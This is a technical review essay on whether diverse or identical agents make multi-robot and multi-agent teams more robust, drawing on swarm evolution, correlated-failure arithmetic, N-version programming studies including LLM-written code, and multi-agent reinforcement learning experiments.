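A specialised swarm can perform worse when it is smaller, even if no robot fails. *Emergence of specialized Collective Behaviors in Evolving Heterogeneous Swarms* (2024) tested the best evolved controller with 10, 20 and 50 robots. Its average score was 0.47 with 50 robots and 0.35 with 10, a drop of about 26%. A version that regulates the swarm's behaviour as it runs dropped by about 18%, from 0.49 to 0.40. The swarms started at these sizes, so the test does not show how the controllers respond to losing robots partway through a task.

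No published experiment appears to have removed agents from both a diverse team and a team of identical agents with similar normal performance, then compared the results. The closest large study is *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which trained teams with and without parameter sharing and disturbed the actions of a single agent. That agent followed its own policy 80% of the time and a random or harmful one 20% of the time. The study lists parameter sharing among the standard practices that can reduce robustness. This is some evidence against identical policies, but it covers many kinds of disturbance at once, and the disturbed agent could still do its job most of the time, unlike an agent that has been lost.

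### Evolved specialists and generalists

Two studies from 2026 measure how hard specialists are to develop and how much a team gains from them, which gives a rough idea of how much losing them would harm the team. Both use evolution instead of reinforcement learning. An evolutionary program scores a population of controllers in simulation, then creates the next generation by copying the better ones with random changes to their weights.

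Robots in both studies move objects from a source area, down a slope, to a nest or target area. Generalists do the whole job, while specialists divide it. Droppers push or release objects onto the slope so that they slide into a storage area called the cache, and collectors carry them from there to the nest. Leafcutter ants divide their work in a similar way.

Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, evolved each behaviour in three separate runs of 100 generations. They tested pairs of robots in ten five-minute trials with seven objects. Pairs of generalists delivered more objects than any dropper–collector pair. The specialists depended on each other, so a weak dropper or collector limited the whole pair. Specialist pairs also had to find and grasp every object twice.

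Some features of the comparison may have hurt the specialists. Each behaviour evolved with one robot alone in the arena, so a specialist that wandered out of its area received sensor readings it had not encountered during evolution. Each specialist was also evaluated for only one minute, compared with four for a generalist, so the two specialists together had half as much simulated time as the generalist.

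The follow-up, *The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, 2026), used a different simulator, teams of two to eight robots and up to 5,000 generations. Droppers and collectors each made up half the team and received half the generations. With enough generations, specialists overtook generalists at every team size, and larger teams needed fewer generations. The table shows the break-even budget and the mean number of objects that the best controllers moved in 60 seconds at the end of evolution.

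| Robots | Break-even (generations) | Generalists: source to target | Droppers: source to cache | Collectors: cache to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 8.4 | 23.4 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 300 | 14.0 | 35.6 | 50.2 |
| 6 | 100 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 63.2 |
| 8 | 30 | 26.0 | 52.8 | 78.0 |

The advantage over generalists was not always statistically significant beyond the break-even point, particularly for teams of two and six. The terrain also favours specialists, since robots drive uphill at a fifth of their normal speed. A generalist has to climb the slope on every trip, while droppers and collectors can stay in their own areas.

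Neither study removed a robot, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. A specialist team can't deliver objects faster than its slower half, so the droppers set the limit in every row. In a team of eight, losing one of four droppers would lower the limit from 52.8 to 44.8, or 15%. Losing one of four collectors would leave it unchanged, since the other three can move 63.2. The generalists' output would fall from 26 to roughly 23, or about 12%, if it changes evenly between the measured team sizes. Even after losing a dropper, the specialists' limit would be nearly twice the output of seven generalists.

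A team of one dropper and one collector would do much worse. Without the dropper, the collector would run out of objects once the cache was empty, and without the collector, the team would deliver nothing more. Two generalists would probably keep about half their output. These figures are upper limits for the specialists, because they come from droppers and collectors that evolved separately with a full supply of objects. They still show the same pattern as the four-agent example, in which specialists without spares are fragile and specialists with spares can beat generalists even after a loss.

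The generalists sometimes specialised. In teams of eight, three evolved controllers spontaneously produced a division of labour, although every robot in a team had the same weights. Robots that started near the source acted as droppers, and those that started near the cache or target acted as collectors. Each stayed in its own part of the arena and avoided crossing the slope. If all the robots at the source failed, the others would probably not replace them. A shared policy therefore does not guarantee that agents can swap roles, since it may tie a role to a place as firmly as separate weights tie it to a robot.

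### Specialisation as a by-product of training

In the foraging task, the designers decided which agents would drop and which would collect. Agents that learn freely may also specialise. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when this happens, using Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it for a shared reward.

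Their prediction comes from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing for how much extra processors speed up a job when they can share only part of it. Let f(i) be the fraction of the job's time that subtask i takes, and Bᵢ the number of agents that can do it at once, given the available pots and the width of the passages. Adding an Nth agent speeds up the subtask by a factor of

sᵢ = min(N, Bᵢ) / min(N − 1, Bᵢ)

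and the whole job by a factor of

S = 1 / Σ ( f(i) / sᵢ )

Suppose cooking takes 40% of the time and there is one pot. For two agents, s is 1 for cooking and 2 for everything else, so S = 1/(0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43. With a second pot and no other obstacles, S is 2. When S is high, each agent can make soup from start to finish without getting in the other's way, but when S is low, a second generalist spends much of its time waiting and the pair does better by dividing the work.

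Mieczkowski and colleagues scored specialisation from 0, when the two agents' mixes of actions were identical, to 1, when they did not overlap. Under this measure, unlike SND, two copies of one policy can count as specialists if they take different jobs.

They trained agents in 3,200 kitchens and kept the best of five training runs for each. Agents specialised more when S was low, with a correlation of −0.49. But the kitchens varied in size, and agents also specialised more in larger ones. In a second experiment that used only 5 × 5 kitchens, the correlation strengthened to −0.67.

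Specialisation was common in the first experiment. About 75% of the pairs scored at least 0.5, and 49% scored above 0.9, which means that the agents had almost no actions in common. A third experiment kept the grid the same size but increased the number of possible situations. Agents specialised more as that number grew, even where generalists would in theory have been faster. Mieczkowski and colleagues suggest that specialising makes learning easier because each agent has to master only a few routes and workstations.

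They also use restaurants to illustrate the risk of specialising. A fine-dining kitchen with a separate chef for each part of the meal is in trouble when a key chef is away, while fry cooks who can all do every job carry on. They did not test this by removing an agent from any of their kitchens. But an agent that has only ever filled the pot has had little practice at serving, so if it loses the partner that serves the soup, the team may deliver nothing. Training can therefore leave a team without cover for a lost member, even on tasks where interchangeable agents would have worked faster.

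## Identical agents and shared weaknesses

The calculations of what a team loses when a member breaks down assumed that agents fail independently. That is reasonable for a burnt-out motor. But fog, a slippery floor or a mistake in the simulator can affect every agent at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault or condition disables several agents at once. It is the basis of Ayanian's argument for diverse robot teams, which has four premises:

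1. Every policy handles some conditions badly.
2. Agents that run the same policy handle the same conditions badly, so one such condition can disable the whole team.
3. Agents with different policies handle different conditions badly.
4. When a condition disables some agents, the others can carry on the work.

Every policy has weak spots, and copies of a policy share them, but the copies receive different observations. A robot that meets an unfamiliar obstacle may get stuck while its copies elsewhere keep working, and the copies fail together only when a condition reaches all of them. The surviving agents may not be able to carry on the work, because they may have been doing something else. Training policies separately may also not give them different weaknesses.

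### The arithmetic of common causes

Suppose three agents can each do a job alone, and each fails in 10% of missions. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of missions. If every failure has a cause that affects all three, they fail together in 10% of missions, and the two extra agents do not lower the failure rate.

Now suppose that a tenth of each agent's failures have a common cause, which strikes in 1% of missions. In the remaining 99%, each agent fails independently with a probability of 9.1%, which keeps its total at 10%. The chance that all three fail is then

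0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.1%

This is eleven times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of it comes from the common cause, so adding agents hardly helps. With ten agents the chance is still 1.0%, compared with one in ten billion if failures were independent.

A similar limit applies when agents pool their estimates. Suppose n robots each estimate the position of a target, and the team uses the average. Each estimate has an error with variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread, and the errors of any two robots have correlation r. The variance of the sum of the errors is ns² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

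s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For five robots, the variance is 0.2s² when r is 0, 0.6s² when r is 0.5, and s² when r is 1. As the team grows, the variance approaches rs². With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand robots have a variance of about 0.5s², only slightly lower than the 0.6s² for five.

### Different jobs and different ways of doing one job

Independent failures are an advantage only if the team can manage without some of its members. The table shows how often a team of three fails if each agent fails in 10% of missions.

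| The team needs | Independent failures | A tenth of failures common | All failures common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10% |
| Any two agents | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| All three agents | 27.1% | 25.6% | 10% |

If each of the three agents has its own essential job, one failure is enough to stop the mission. Independent failures are then worse than failures that coincide, because they stop more missions.

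The argument about shared weaknesses therefore supports only diversity among agents that do the same job in different ways. A goalkeeper and an attacker do different jobs, and neither covers for the other. Two warehouse robots might both deliver shelves, one by following lines on the floor and the other by keeping a fixed distance from the walls. If dust covers the lines, the robot that follows the walls can still deliver.

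SND doesn't distinguish between these cases, because in both the agents act differently given the same observation. A team of specialists can have a high SND and no protection against a common cause of failure. A team with two identical agents in each role has some protection against random breakdowns, but none against a condition that both copies handle badly. Protecting against both requires spare agents that do the same job in a different way.

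### Insurance in ecosystems

Yachi and Loreau proposed in 1999 that having many species gives an ecosystem the same kind of protection against changing conditions, because some species do well when others do badly. *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* describes two ways this can work. A buffering effect makes the ecosystem's output vary less over time, and a performance-enhancing effect raises its average output.

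Suppose one grass yields 8 tonnes in a wet year and 4 in a dry year, another does the reverse, and wet and dry years are equally common. Either grass alone averages 6 tonnes but varies widely from year to year. A field planted half with each yields 6 tonnes every year, which is the buffering effect. If the grass that suits the year also spreads at the other's expense, the yield rises towards 8 tonnes every year, which is the performance-enhancing effect.

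Both effects depend on species reacting differently to the same disturbance. Ecologists call this response diversity, and *Combining field experiments and predictive models* describes it as a requirement for insurance. The paper distinguishes response diversity from complementarity, in which species use different resources. The shelf-carrying robots differ from the soccer players in a similar way.

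The analogy has limits. A species that suits the conditions can multiply, but a robot team has a fixed membership, so it can gain the performance-enhancing effect only if it can move work to the agents that are coping best. The hypothesis also concerns how well total output holds up while conditions change, which is closer to robustness than to resilience in the strict sense. Species evolve their tolerances over long periods, while the policies in a team are usually trained together in one simulator.

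### Programs written several times

Software engineers have tested the idea more directly. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. The method is modelled on hardware, where engineers install spare copies of critical parts. Those copies tend to wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a multi-university study led by NASA, points out that design mistakes do not necessarily cause failures at different times. Hardware copies can also fail from a common cause, as when an aircraft crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

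Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar readings to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared each version's 241 yes-or-no outputs per case with those of a carefully checked reference program.

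Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. That excess is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. On two cases, eight versions failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. One part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0° or 180°. More than one programmer remembered only one of these angles. As a result, one version failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in all 37 of those cases. The programmers also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Some parts may lead different people into the same mistakes.

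Supporters of N-version programming, including its co-inventor Algirdas Avizienis, objected that the students had followed no disciplined process, that the program was small, and that a study at UCLA had found almost no identical faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether failures coincided. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The NASA-led study, which used a development process similar to UCLA's, also found that its 20 versions did not fail independently, so it is hard to blame the original result on the students' process.

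The reply also stressed that the experiment showed only that the independence assumption was wrong for this problem, not that extra versions are useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated from the same data that a majority vote of three versions failed 19 times less often, on average, than a single version. If the failures had been independent, the published failure rates imply that the vote would have failed about 640 times less often.

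The benefit of voting also varied widely. In the NASA data, which included simulated sensor failures, voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64. It helped least, by a factor of 2 to 5, in the four conditions where single versions were already most reliable. Littlewood and colleagues found roughly the opposite trend in Knight and Leveson's data when they removed the least reliable versions one by one, and concluded that nobody can predict the direction of the dependence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. For example, critical aircraft systems are allowed to fail at most about once in a billion hours, and no one can run a test that long.

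AI has made extra versions inexpensive to produce, and Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used it to repeat the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original missile specification to five AI coding tools running 23 models, and obtained 48 versions in three programming languages that passed the entry test. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them, and a vote among three versions can't correct a mistake that two of them make.

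Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. However, more than half of the 387 came from a single version that failed 10,469 times, so much of the improvement came from outvoting that version.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs from twelve language models on a wider range of problems, 224 in all. A vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. This fell to 24% when all five came from the same model. Varying the instructions given to the model made almost no difference.

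Groups of programs from one model were nevertheless slightly more reliable, with 94% of five-program votes fully correct against 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the initial screening, and the benefit of combining programs with different weaknesses doesn't make up for using worse ones.

### Parameter sharing under thirteen disturbances

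These programs all received the same input and did not need to cooperate, so they provide only indirect evidence about teams of agents. The most extensive evidence on trained teams comes from *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which Li and colleagues changed one training choice at a time, including whether agents share a network.

Li and colleagues trained 34 variants of their teams on each of 18 tasks, with five random seeds, using three common algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO). In six tasks, simulated robot hands manipulated objects together, and in another six, drones flew in groups. Three tasks involved traffic control, and three involved regulating the voltage of a power network with 6 to 38 agents. They tested each trained team once under normal conditions, 13 times with a disturbance present (to measure robustness),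 and 13 times from the states in which the disturbances had left it (to measure resilience).

The study ran 82,620 experiments, the product of 5 seeds, 18 tasks, 34 variants and 27 tests. They come from about 3,060 trained teams, with 27 experiments per team.

| Target | Forms of disturbance | Agents affected | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise, worst-case errors at each step, errors from a trained attacker | All agents weakly, or one agent strongly | 6 |
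| Actions | Random actions, worst-case actions at each step, actions from a trained attacker | All agents weakly, or one agent strongly | 6 |
| Environment | Altered settings, such as the size of obstacles or the demand for power | All agents | 1 |

None of the disturbances removes an agent. The closest is a trained attacker that controls one agent's actions, 20% of the time according to the paper's main text but all the time according to its appendix.

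Agents had separate networks by default. Switching to a shared network often reduced normal performance, robustness and resilience, and the overall effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Li and colleagues found the same split as Kim and colleagues on other benchmarks without disturbances. Sharing was better in a StarCraft battle between two teams of three identical units (18.6 against 11.6) and worse for a simulated four-legged robot controlled by several agents (about 12,300 against 17,300).

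In a further analysis, Li and colleagues chose the best combination of settings for each task and used regression to estimate how much each setting contributed. Sharing a network had a positive effect, which they attribute to the interchangeable agents in the traffic tasks. They therefore recommend sharing a network when agents are alike and using separate networks when they are not.

The recommendation is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the size of the study suggests. The main text lists traffic among the environments whose agents differ and need distinct strategies, but the appendix describes the traffic agents as alike. The regression also uses the best combination for each task, so its data on sharing come mainly from tasks where sharing had already worked well.

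Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the overall harm from sharing. Learning what each individual agent should do may be harder with a shared network, and a shared policy may be more vulnerable when a disturbance affects the other agents. Only the second explanation concerns shared weaknesses, and the data can't distinguish between the two. Sharing also reduced performance without any disturbance, and a team that performs worse in normal conditions will often also perform worse under noise. In the same study, normal performance was closely linked to robustness under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as disturbances became more severe.

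If shared weaknesses were the main problem, sharing should do the most damage when a disturbance reaches every agent. The reported effect of sharing is an average over the 13 disturbances, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

The study found that robustness to one kind of disturbance did not carry over to others. A policy with one weakness therefore doesn't necessarily have the others, so it should be possible to build a team whose members have different weak points.

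Designers can also improve robustness without making agents differ. Li and colleagues raised normal performance by 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60% on average by choosing the best settings for each task. Because they used these same scores to choose the settings, some of the improvement may not carry over to new tests. Keeping the best version of a team seen during training, instead of the last one, raised robustness by 14%.

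### Do separate policies have separate weaknesses?

The argument for diversity also depends on separately trained policies failing under different conditions. This is doubtful, because the agents in a diverse team usually learn in the same episodes, with the same algorithm, simulator and reward. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, every agent may learn to brake too late, even if each has its own network.

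Agents can also share gaps in experience. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two drones had learned to fly to a shared goal from a distance. When an episode started with both already near the goal, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then had trouble holding their position. Drones with separate networks, the default in the study, would have had the same gap in their training.

A team's weaknesses also depended partly on its training algorithm, even when agents had separate networks. Teams trained with MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, while teams trained with MAPPO or HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG's advantage comes from the random noise it adds to agents' actions throughout training. They attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO to a network that evaluates the whole team during training, but this is less convincing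 because MADDPG has one too.

Even policies trained with no contact at all can fail together, because some conditions are harder than others. David Eckhardt and Larry Lee analysed this problem for software in 1985, and the same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose 90% of conditions are easy, and a newly trained policy fails on 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and it fails on 55% of those. Its overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 10%. If two policies learn independently, the chance that both fail is

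0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3%

The two policies' joint failure rate is more than three times the 1% found by multiplying their overall failure rates. They exchanged no information, but they fail together because conditions such as dense fog are difficult for both.

The result changes if the policies learn in ways that make different conditions hard. Suppose each still finds 10% of conditions hard, but the two sets don't overlap. On 80% of conditions, both policies have a 5% failure rate, and on the other 20%, one has a rate of 5% and the other 55%. Both fail in

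0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.8%

of cases, which is less than the 1% for independent failures. Deliberate differences in training can therefore do better than independence, whereas random differences between training runs can't be expected to.

This suggests training some agents with MADDPG and others with MAPPO, or training them in simulators with different assumptions about friction and sensors, as Ayanian proposes for robot controllers. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware engineers do something similar when they search for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. But agents trained separately have not practised together, and may coordinate badly even when nothing goes wrong.

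Researchers could check whether two policies share weaknesses by adapting the test that Nogueira and colleagues used for programs. They would run each policy in the same job under the same T conditions and count the failures, Fᵢ and Fⱼ. If the failures were unrelated, the policies would be expected to fail together on FᵢFⱼ/T conditions, which is 4.5 if each fails on 30 of 200. If they failed together on 20, the excess would be more than eight standard deviations, and neither would be much of a backup for the other. Most comparisons of shared and separate policies report average rewards, which can't show this overlap because two policies can have the same average whether they fail on the same conditions or on different ones.

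## Skills retained from earlier disturbances and varied training

Two more arguments for diverse teams concern training history, which partly determines whether two agents fail under the same conditions. The first is that a diverse team that has learned to cope with a disturbance keeps the skill after the disturbance passes, so it is ready if the disturbance returns. The second is that agents that act differently encounter a wider range of situations while they learn, which prepares them for new ones.

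### A flock that learns to shelter from wind

Bettini and colleagues call this kind of retained skill "latent resilience", because it does not affect the reward until the team needs it. They demonstrated it with a simulated task called Flocking in Wind. Two agents, one circular and one triangular, must travel north at 0.5 metres per second while staying 1 metre apart. They start roughly side by side, in a random order, and share a reward for reducing their errors in speed and spacing.

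The disturbance is a wind blowing south, against the agents. The triangular agent can deflect it, so less wind reaches the circular agent the more directly it flies behind the triangular one. While the wind blows, the team earns an extra reward that rises as the total wind on its members falls. If the full wind on one agent counts as 1, the total is 2 when they fly side by side and 1 when the triangular agent is directly in front. The total is also 2 when the circular agent is in front, because it does not shield the triangular one.

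The experiment again compared separate networks (HetGPPO) with a shared one (GPPO). Each agent observed its own velocity and the other's relative position and velocity, but these observations did not indicate which agent was the triangle. Bettini and colleagues trained each kind of team 11 times, with 300 episodes per training iteration, and switched the wind on and off during training.

| Iterations | Wind | Reward, separate policies | SND, separate policies | Reward, shared policy |
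|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | Off | Reaches the best possible | 0.5 or less | Reaches the best possible |
| 100–400 | On | Rises gradually as the agents learn to shelter | Rises | Misses the reward for sheltering |
| 400–600 | Off | Same as before the wind | Stays raised | Same as before the wind |
| From 600 | On | At its maximum immediately | Lower than in the first windy phase | Misses the reward for sheltering again |

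In the first calm phase, both teams flew north in the formation they started in. They had no reason to change it, and doing so would have made their speed somewhat less accurate. When the wind began, the agents with separate policies slowly learned to put the triangle in front. They kept flying this way after the wind stopped, so they had nothing to relearn when it came back.

This did not show in the reward during the second calm phase because the wind term was zero. In still air, two agents 1 metre apart earn the same reward whether they fly side by side or in line. It does show in SND. When an agent observes its teammate directly ahead, the circle should stay where it is, but the triangle should move to the front. A team that reliably keeps the triangle in front therefore needs two policies that act differently in such situations, which keeps SND up.

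However, a raised SND shows only that the policies still differ. Policies can also drift apart without serving any purpose, as they did in Patel and Jerath's package-balancing agents. What happened at iteration 600 is stronger evidence of a retained skill. The researchers could have found that skill earlier by copying the team's weights during the calm and testing the copy in wind. But SND can hint at a retained skill without anyone having to guess which disturbance to test.

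### A gap that narrows

The same group found this pattern again in Dynamic Passage, a variant of the passage task with two linked robots of different sizes. This time both gaps start wide enough for either robot, but one later narrows so that the large robot no longer fits. As before, the robots observe neither the gap sizes nor their own sizes. The researchers trained each kind of team six times, with 60,000 time steps per iteration.

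For the first 100 iterations the gaps were wide. Both teams learned to cross, and the team with separate policies ended up with a low SND because its robots had no need to act differently. At iteration 100 one gap narrowed, and both teams' rewards fell to 0.5, meaning they got through about half the time. Over the next 600 iterations the team with separate policies became more diverse and learned to send the large robot to the wide gap, which the team with the shared policy never learned to do. At iteration 700 the gap widened again and both teams returned to their original reward, but SND stayed high in the team with separate policies. When the gap narrowed again at iteration 900, that team's reward did not change, while the team with the shared policy did as badly as it had the first time.

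A success rate of one half is what chance would give a pair that can cross but doesn't know which robot belongs in which gap. In the earlier version of the task, where the gaps differed from the start, a shared policy never got through. Here it learned to cross while neither robot could pick the wrong gap, and it kept trying afterwards.

Both teams fell to the same level at iteration 100, so having separate networks gave no protection against a disturbance that the team had not yet met. The diverse team's advantage appeared only after long practice, up to 36 million time steps in Dynamic Passage and 90,000 windy episodes in Flocking in Wind. A team whose weights are fixed at deployment gets no such practice, so it would benefit from diversity only if its designers had already trained it on that disturbance.

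### Diversity or missing information?

In both tasks, the right response depends on which agent has which body. Only the diverse team had this information, because each of its networks always controlled the same body. The shared policy could not express the solution, so it could not have retained it. The advantage of separate networks in these tasks therefore has little to do with memory for skills.

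The shared policy could still have done somewhat better on the wind task. One agent usually starts slightly ahead of the other, so a rule that whichever agent is ahead moves to the front would have put the triangle in front about half the time and cut the average total wind from about 2 to 1.5. The policy did not learn this rule, perhaps because moving into line makes the agents' speed somewhat less accurate and has no benefit when the order is wrong.

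To separate the effect of diversity from that of information, an experimenter would need four kinds of team instead of two:

| | The policy can tell which body it controls | The policy cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Each network always controls the same body (tested) | The networks swap bodies at random between episodes |
| One shared network | Each agent's input includes a fixed marker for its body | No marker (tested) |

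The published comparison covers two opposite corners of this table, so its two teams differ in both respects. If missing information explains the result, both teams in the left column should learn to shelter and both in the right column should fail. If separate networks help in themselves, the top left team should still beat the one below it, by learning sooner or keeping the skill better.

A marker might not close the whole gap in the wind task, though the outcome is hard to predict. In Bettini and colleagues' rowing task, a shared policy given an agent index still earned less than separate policies. Updates to a shared network can also overwrite what it learned before, as Christianos and colleagues suggested for teams with several goals. But the wind task has only two bodies and one simple rule about who goes first, so one network would have much less to retain.

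SND could not show whether a team had kept the skill, because it is zero for any shared policy. To find out, the experimenter would have to save copies of each team throughout the calm phase and test them in wind.

### A skill that costs nothing to keep

Neural networks often lose a skill when training moves on to something else. These teams didn't, most likely because training changes a policy in the direction of higher reward, and here no change would have raised it. In still air, flying in line earns as much as flying side by side, and when both gaps are wide, it makes little difference which robot takes which gap.

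Many useful precautions do reduce performance when there is no disturbance. A robot that keeps well away from a ledge in case of gusts takes a longer route on calm days. If flying in line in still air slightly reduced the flock's reward, the best policy would be to line up only when the wind blows, and the agents would have to detect the wind, for instance from a loss of speed. Training during a long calm would then gradually remove the formation, because lining up would lower the reward. Neither experiment included a case like this, and in both the disturbance was absent for only 200 iterations.

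Designers who know which disturbances to expect can also avoid the problem by mixing disturbed and undisturbed episodes throughout training, as RADAR and MARTA do with failing agents. The team then never goes long without practising its response to a disturbance, whatever kind of policy it has. Latent resilience is more valuable for robots that keep learning after deployment, where conditions come and go by themselves. The group that ran Dynamic Passage names continual learning on real robots as its next step.

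Team size also limits the result. Both tasks have two agents with one role each, so if the triangular agent broke down, the circular one would have no shelter, even if it remembered its place. In a larger flock, SND would also change less when one agent behaved differently. If one triangular agent is at a behavioural distance x from n − 1 others that behave identically, only n − 1 of the team's n(n − 1)/2 pairs differ, so SND is 2x/n. That is x with two agents but only 0.2x with ten, which could be hard to tell from ordinary variation between training runs.

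### Ten thousand soccer matches

Agents with different policies go to different places, which can make their training more varied. In the Pac-Men task, only the teams held to a high SND found the food at the end of the longest corridor. A policy trained on more situations should then be better prepared for new ones.

The main evidence is a contest in simulated five-a-side soccer between two teams of mechanically identical players. One team's players all had the same policy, while DiCo held the other team's behavioural diversity at an SND of 0.2. Both trained against the same hand-coded opponents, which grew stronger during training, and by the end both scored against them in nearly every match. The researchers then had the best team of each kind play each other 10,000 times. Neither had faced a learned opponent before.

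The diverse team won 50.6% of the matches. It also had more possession, touched the ball more often and spent more time in the other team's half. Each match ended with the first goal, or as a draw after 500 time steps, so the other 49.4% were draws or losses, and the size of the advantage depends on how many were draws. If there were no draws, the team lost 49.4% of the matches, and the margin could easily be chance even over 10,000 matches. If half of the remaining matches were draws, it won about twice as often as it lost. The differences in possession and territory fit a clear advantage better than a near tie.

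The researchers argue that the diverse players were more resilient to an unfamiliar opponent because they had experienced several styles of play in training, while the identical players had experienced only one. Their descriptions of the matches suggest a simpler reason, which is that the diverse team had a better strategy. Identical players crowded around the ball, leaving nobody to defend once an opponent got past them. Diverse players spread out, and one stayed in goal. Crowding was enough to beat the hand-coded opponents, so training did not discourage it. If strategy explains the result, the diverse team might have won just as often if both teams had practised against each other.

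A fairer test of the training argument would have both teams play the same unfamiliar opponents and compare how much each team's results dropped relative to its matches against familiar opponents. It would also need more than one trained team of each kind, since the same two teams played in all 10,000 matches.

With completely separate networks, the goalkeeper's network learns only from what the goalkeeper observes, which may be less varied than what a shared network receives from all five positions. DiCo avoids this because the common part of its policies learns from every agent's experience. The argument about varied experience therefore suits partly shared teams better than teams with completely separate networks.

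### Practice with unfamiliar teammates

Teammates are another source of variety. Agents that always train with the same partners can settle on private conventions, such as passing on the left, and do badly with anyone who does not follow them. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to work with partners never met in training. If varied experience prepares agents for the unfamiliar, practice with varied partners should improve this ability.

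LeRoy and Kolb (2025), in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, tested this with two simulated drones that chase targets and two observers that help the drones see them. Their method, Rotating Policy Training (RPT), gives each of the four agents a pool of three policies, each trained with a different learning algorithm. It picks one policy per agent at random at the start of every episode, so no agent can rely on particular teammates. They compared RPT with ordinary independent PPO (IPPO) training, in which each agent has its own network and always learns alongside the same three others, and with a team in which the two drones shared one network and the two observers shared another.

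After training, LeRoy and Kolb replaced one agent in each episode with a policy trained separately using the DDQN algorithm. The table gives the mean reward and its standard deviation.

| Training | With familiar teammates | With an unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---|---|
| Shared networks | −4.20 ± 24.71 | 6.00 ± 35.93 |
| IPPO | 125.06 ± 141.62 | 129.38 ± 153.70 |
| RPT | 153.38 ± 157.39 | 174.52 ± 180.29 |

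The agents from ordinary training performed no worse when an unfamiliar agent joined. RPT scored higher, but LeRoy and Kolb judge the difference not statistically significant. RPT also needed 9 million time steps of training rather than 3 million, because each policy in its pool played only a third of the time. LeRoy and Kolb suggest that ordinary training already provides variety, since an agent's teammates change as they learn. If anything, the test favoured RPT, because its pool included a policy trained with DQN, the algorithm from which DDQN derives.

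However, LeRoy and Kolb's case for "no difference" is weaker than it looks because it relies on overlapping standard deviations, which measure how much single episodes vary rather than how uncertain the averages are. With deviations this large, a 45-point gap would pass the usual significance test after a little over 100 independent episodes per method. The results are consistent with no benefit from rotation, but also with a fairly large one.

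These results are even weaker evidence about shared policies. The team with shared networks also failed with its familiar teammates, so private conventions can't explain its poor score with an unfamiliar one. The study casts doubt only on the idea that agents need deliberately varied partners in training. It isn't evidence against separate policies, since every IPPO agent had its own network.

### Which variety helps

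In later tests, partner variety helped more, particularly when the surroundings were also new. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a foraging task in which two agents on a grid earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals and stay there. Some training methods always kept the goals in the same places, while others put them in many different places. The researchers then tested each agent with goals in new places, with new partners, and with both.

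Agents trained with fixed goals failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with a varied population of partners. A policy that trained with copies of itself over many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, it earned about half as much as an agent trained on many positions and many partners, a method Zhang and colleagues call Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). So a team of identical agents can get much of its varied experience from a varied environment, without behavioural diversity. That experience does not teach it to work with agents that follow other conventions.

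CECP also earned the highest average score in the cooking game Overcooked, where Zhang and colleagues had 73 people each play for 200 time steps with each of six AI partners on two kitchen layouts. Participants rated CECP more adaptable and less frustrating than the other partners. It achieved both results without having trained on either layout, although four of the other partners had trained on those layouts.

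CECP's success depended on an extra task as well as on variety. Besides choosing an action, it has to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner. Without this task, its scores with unfamiliar partners dropped clearly. Zhang and colleagues also report that an earlier attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, using standard networks, had not performed well.

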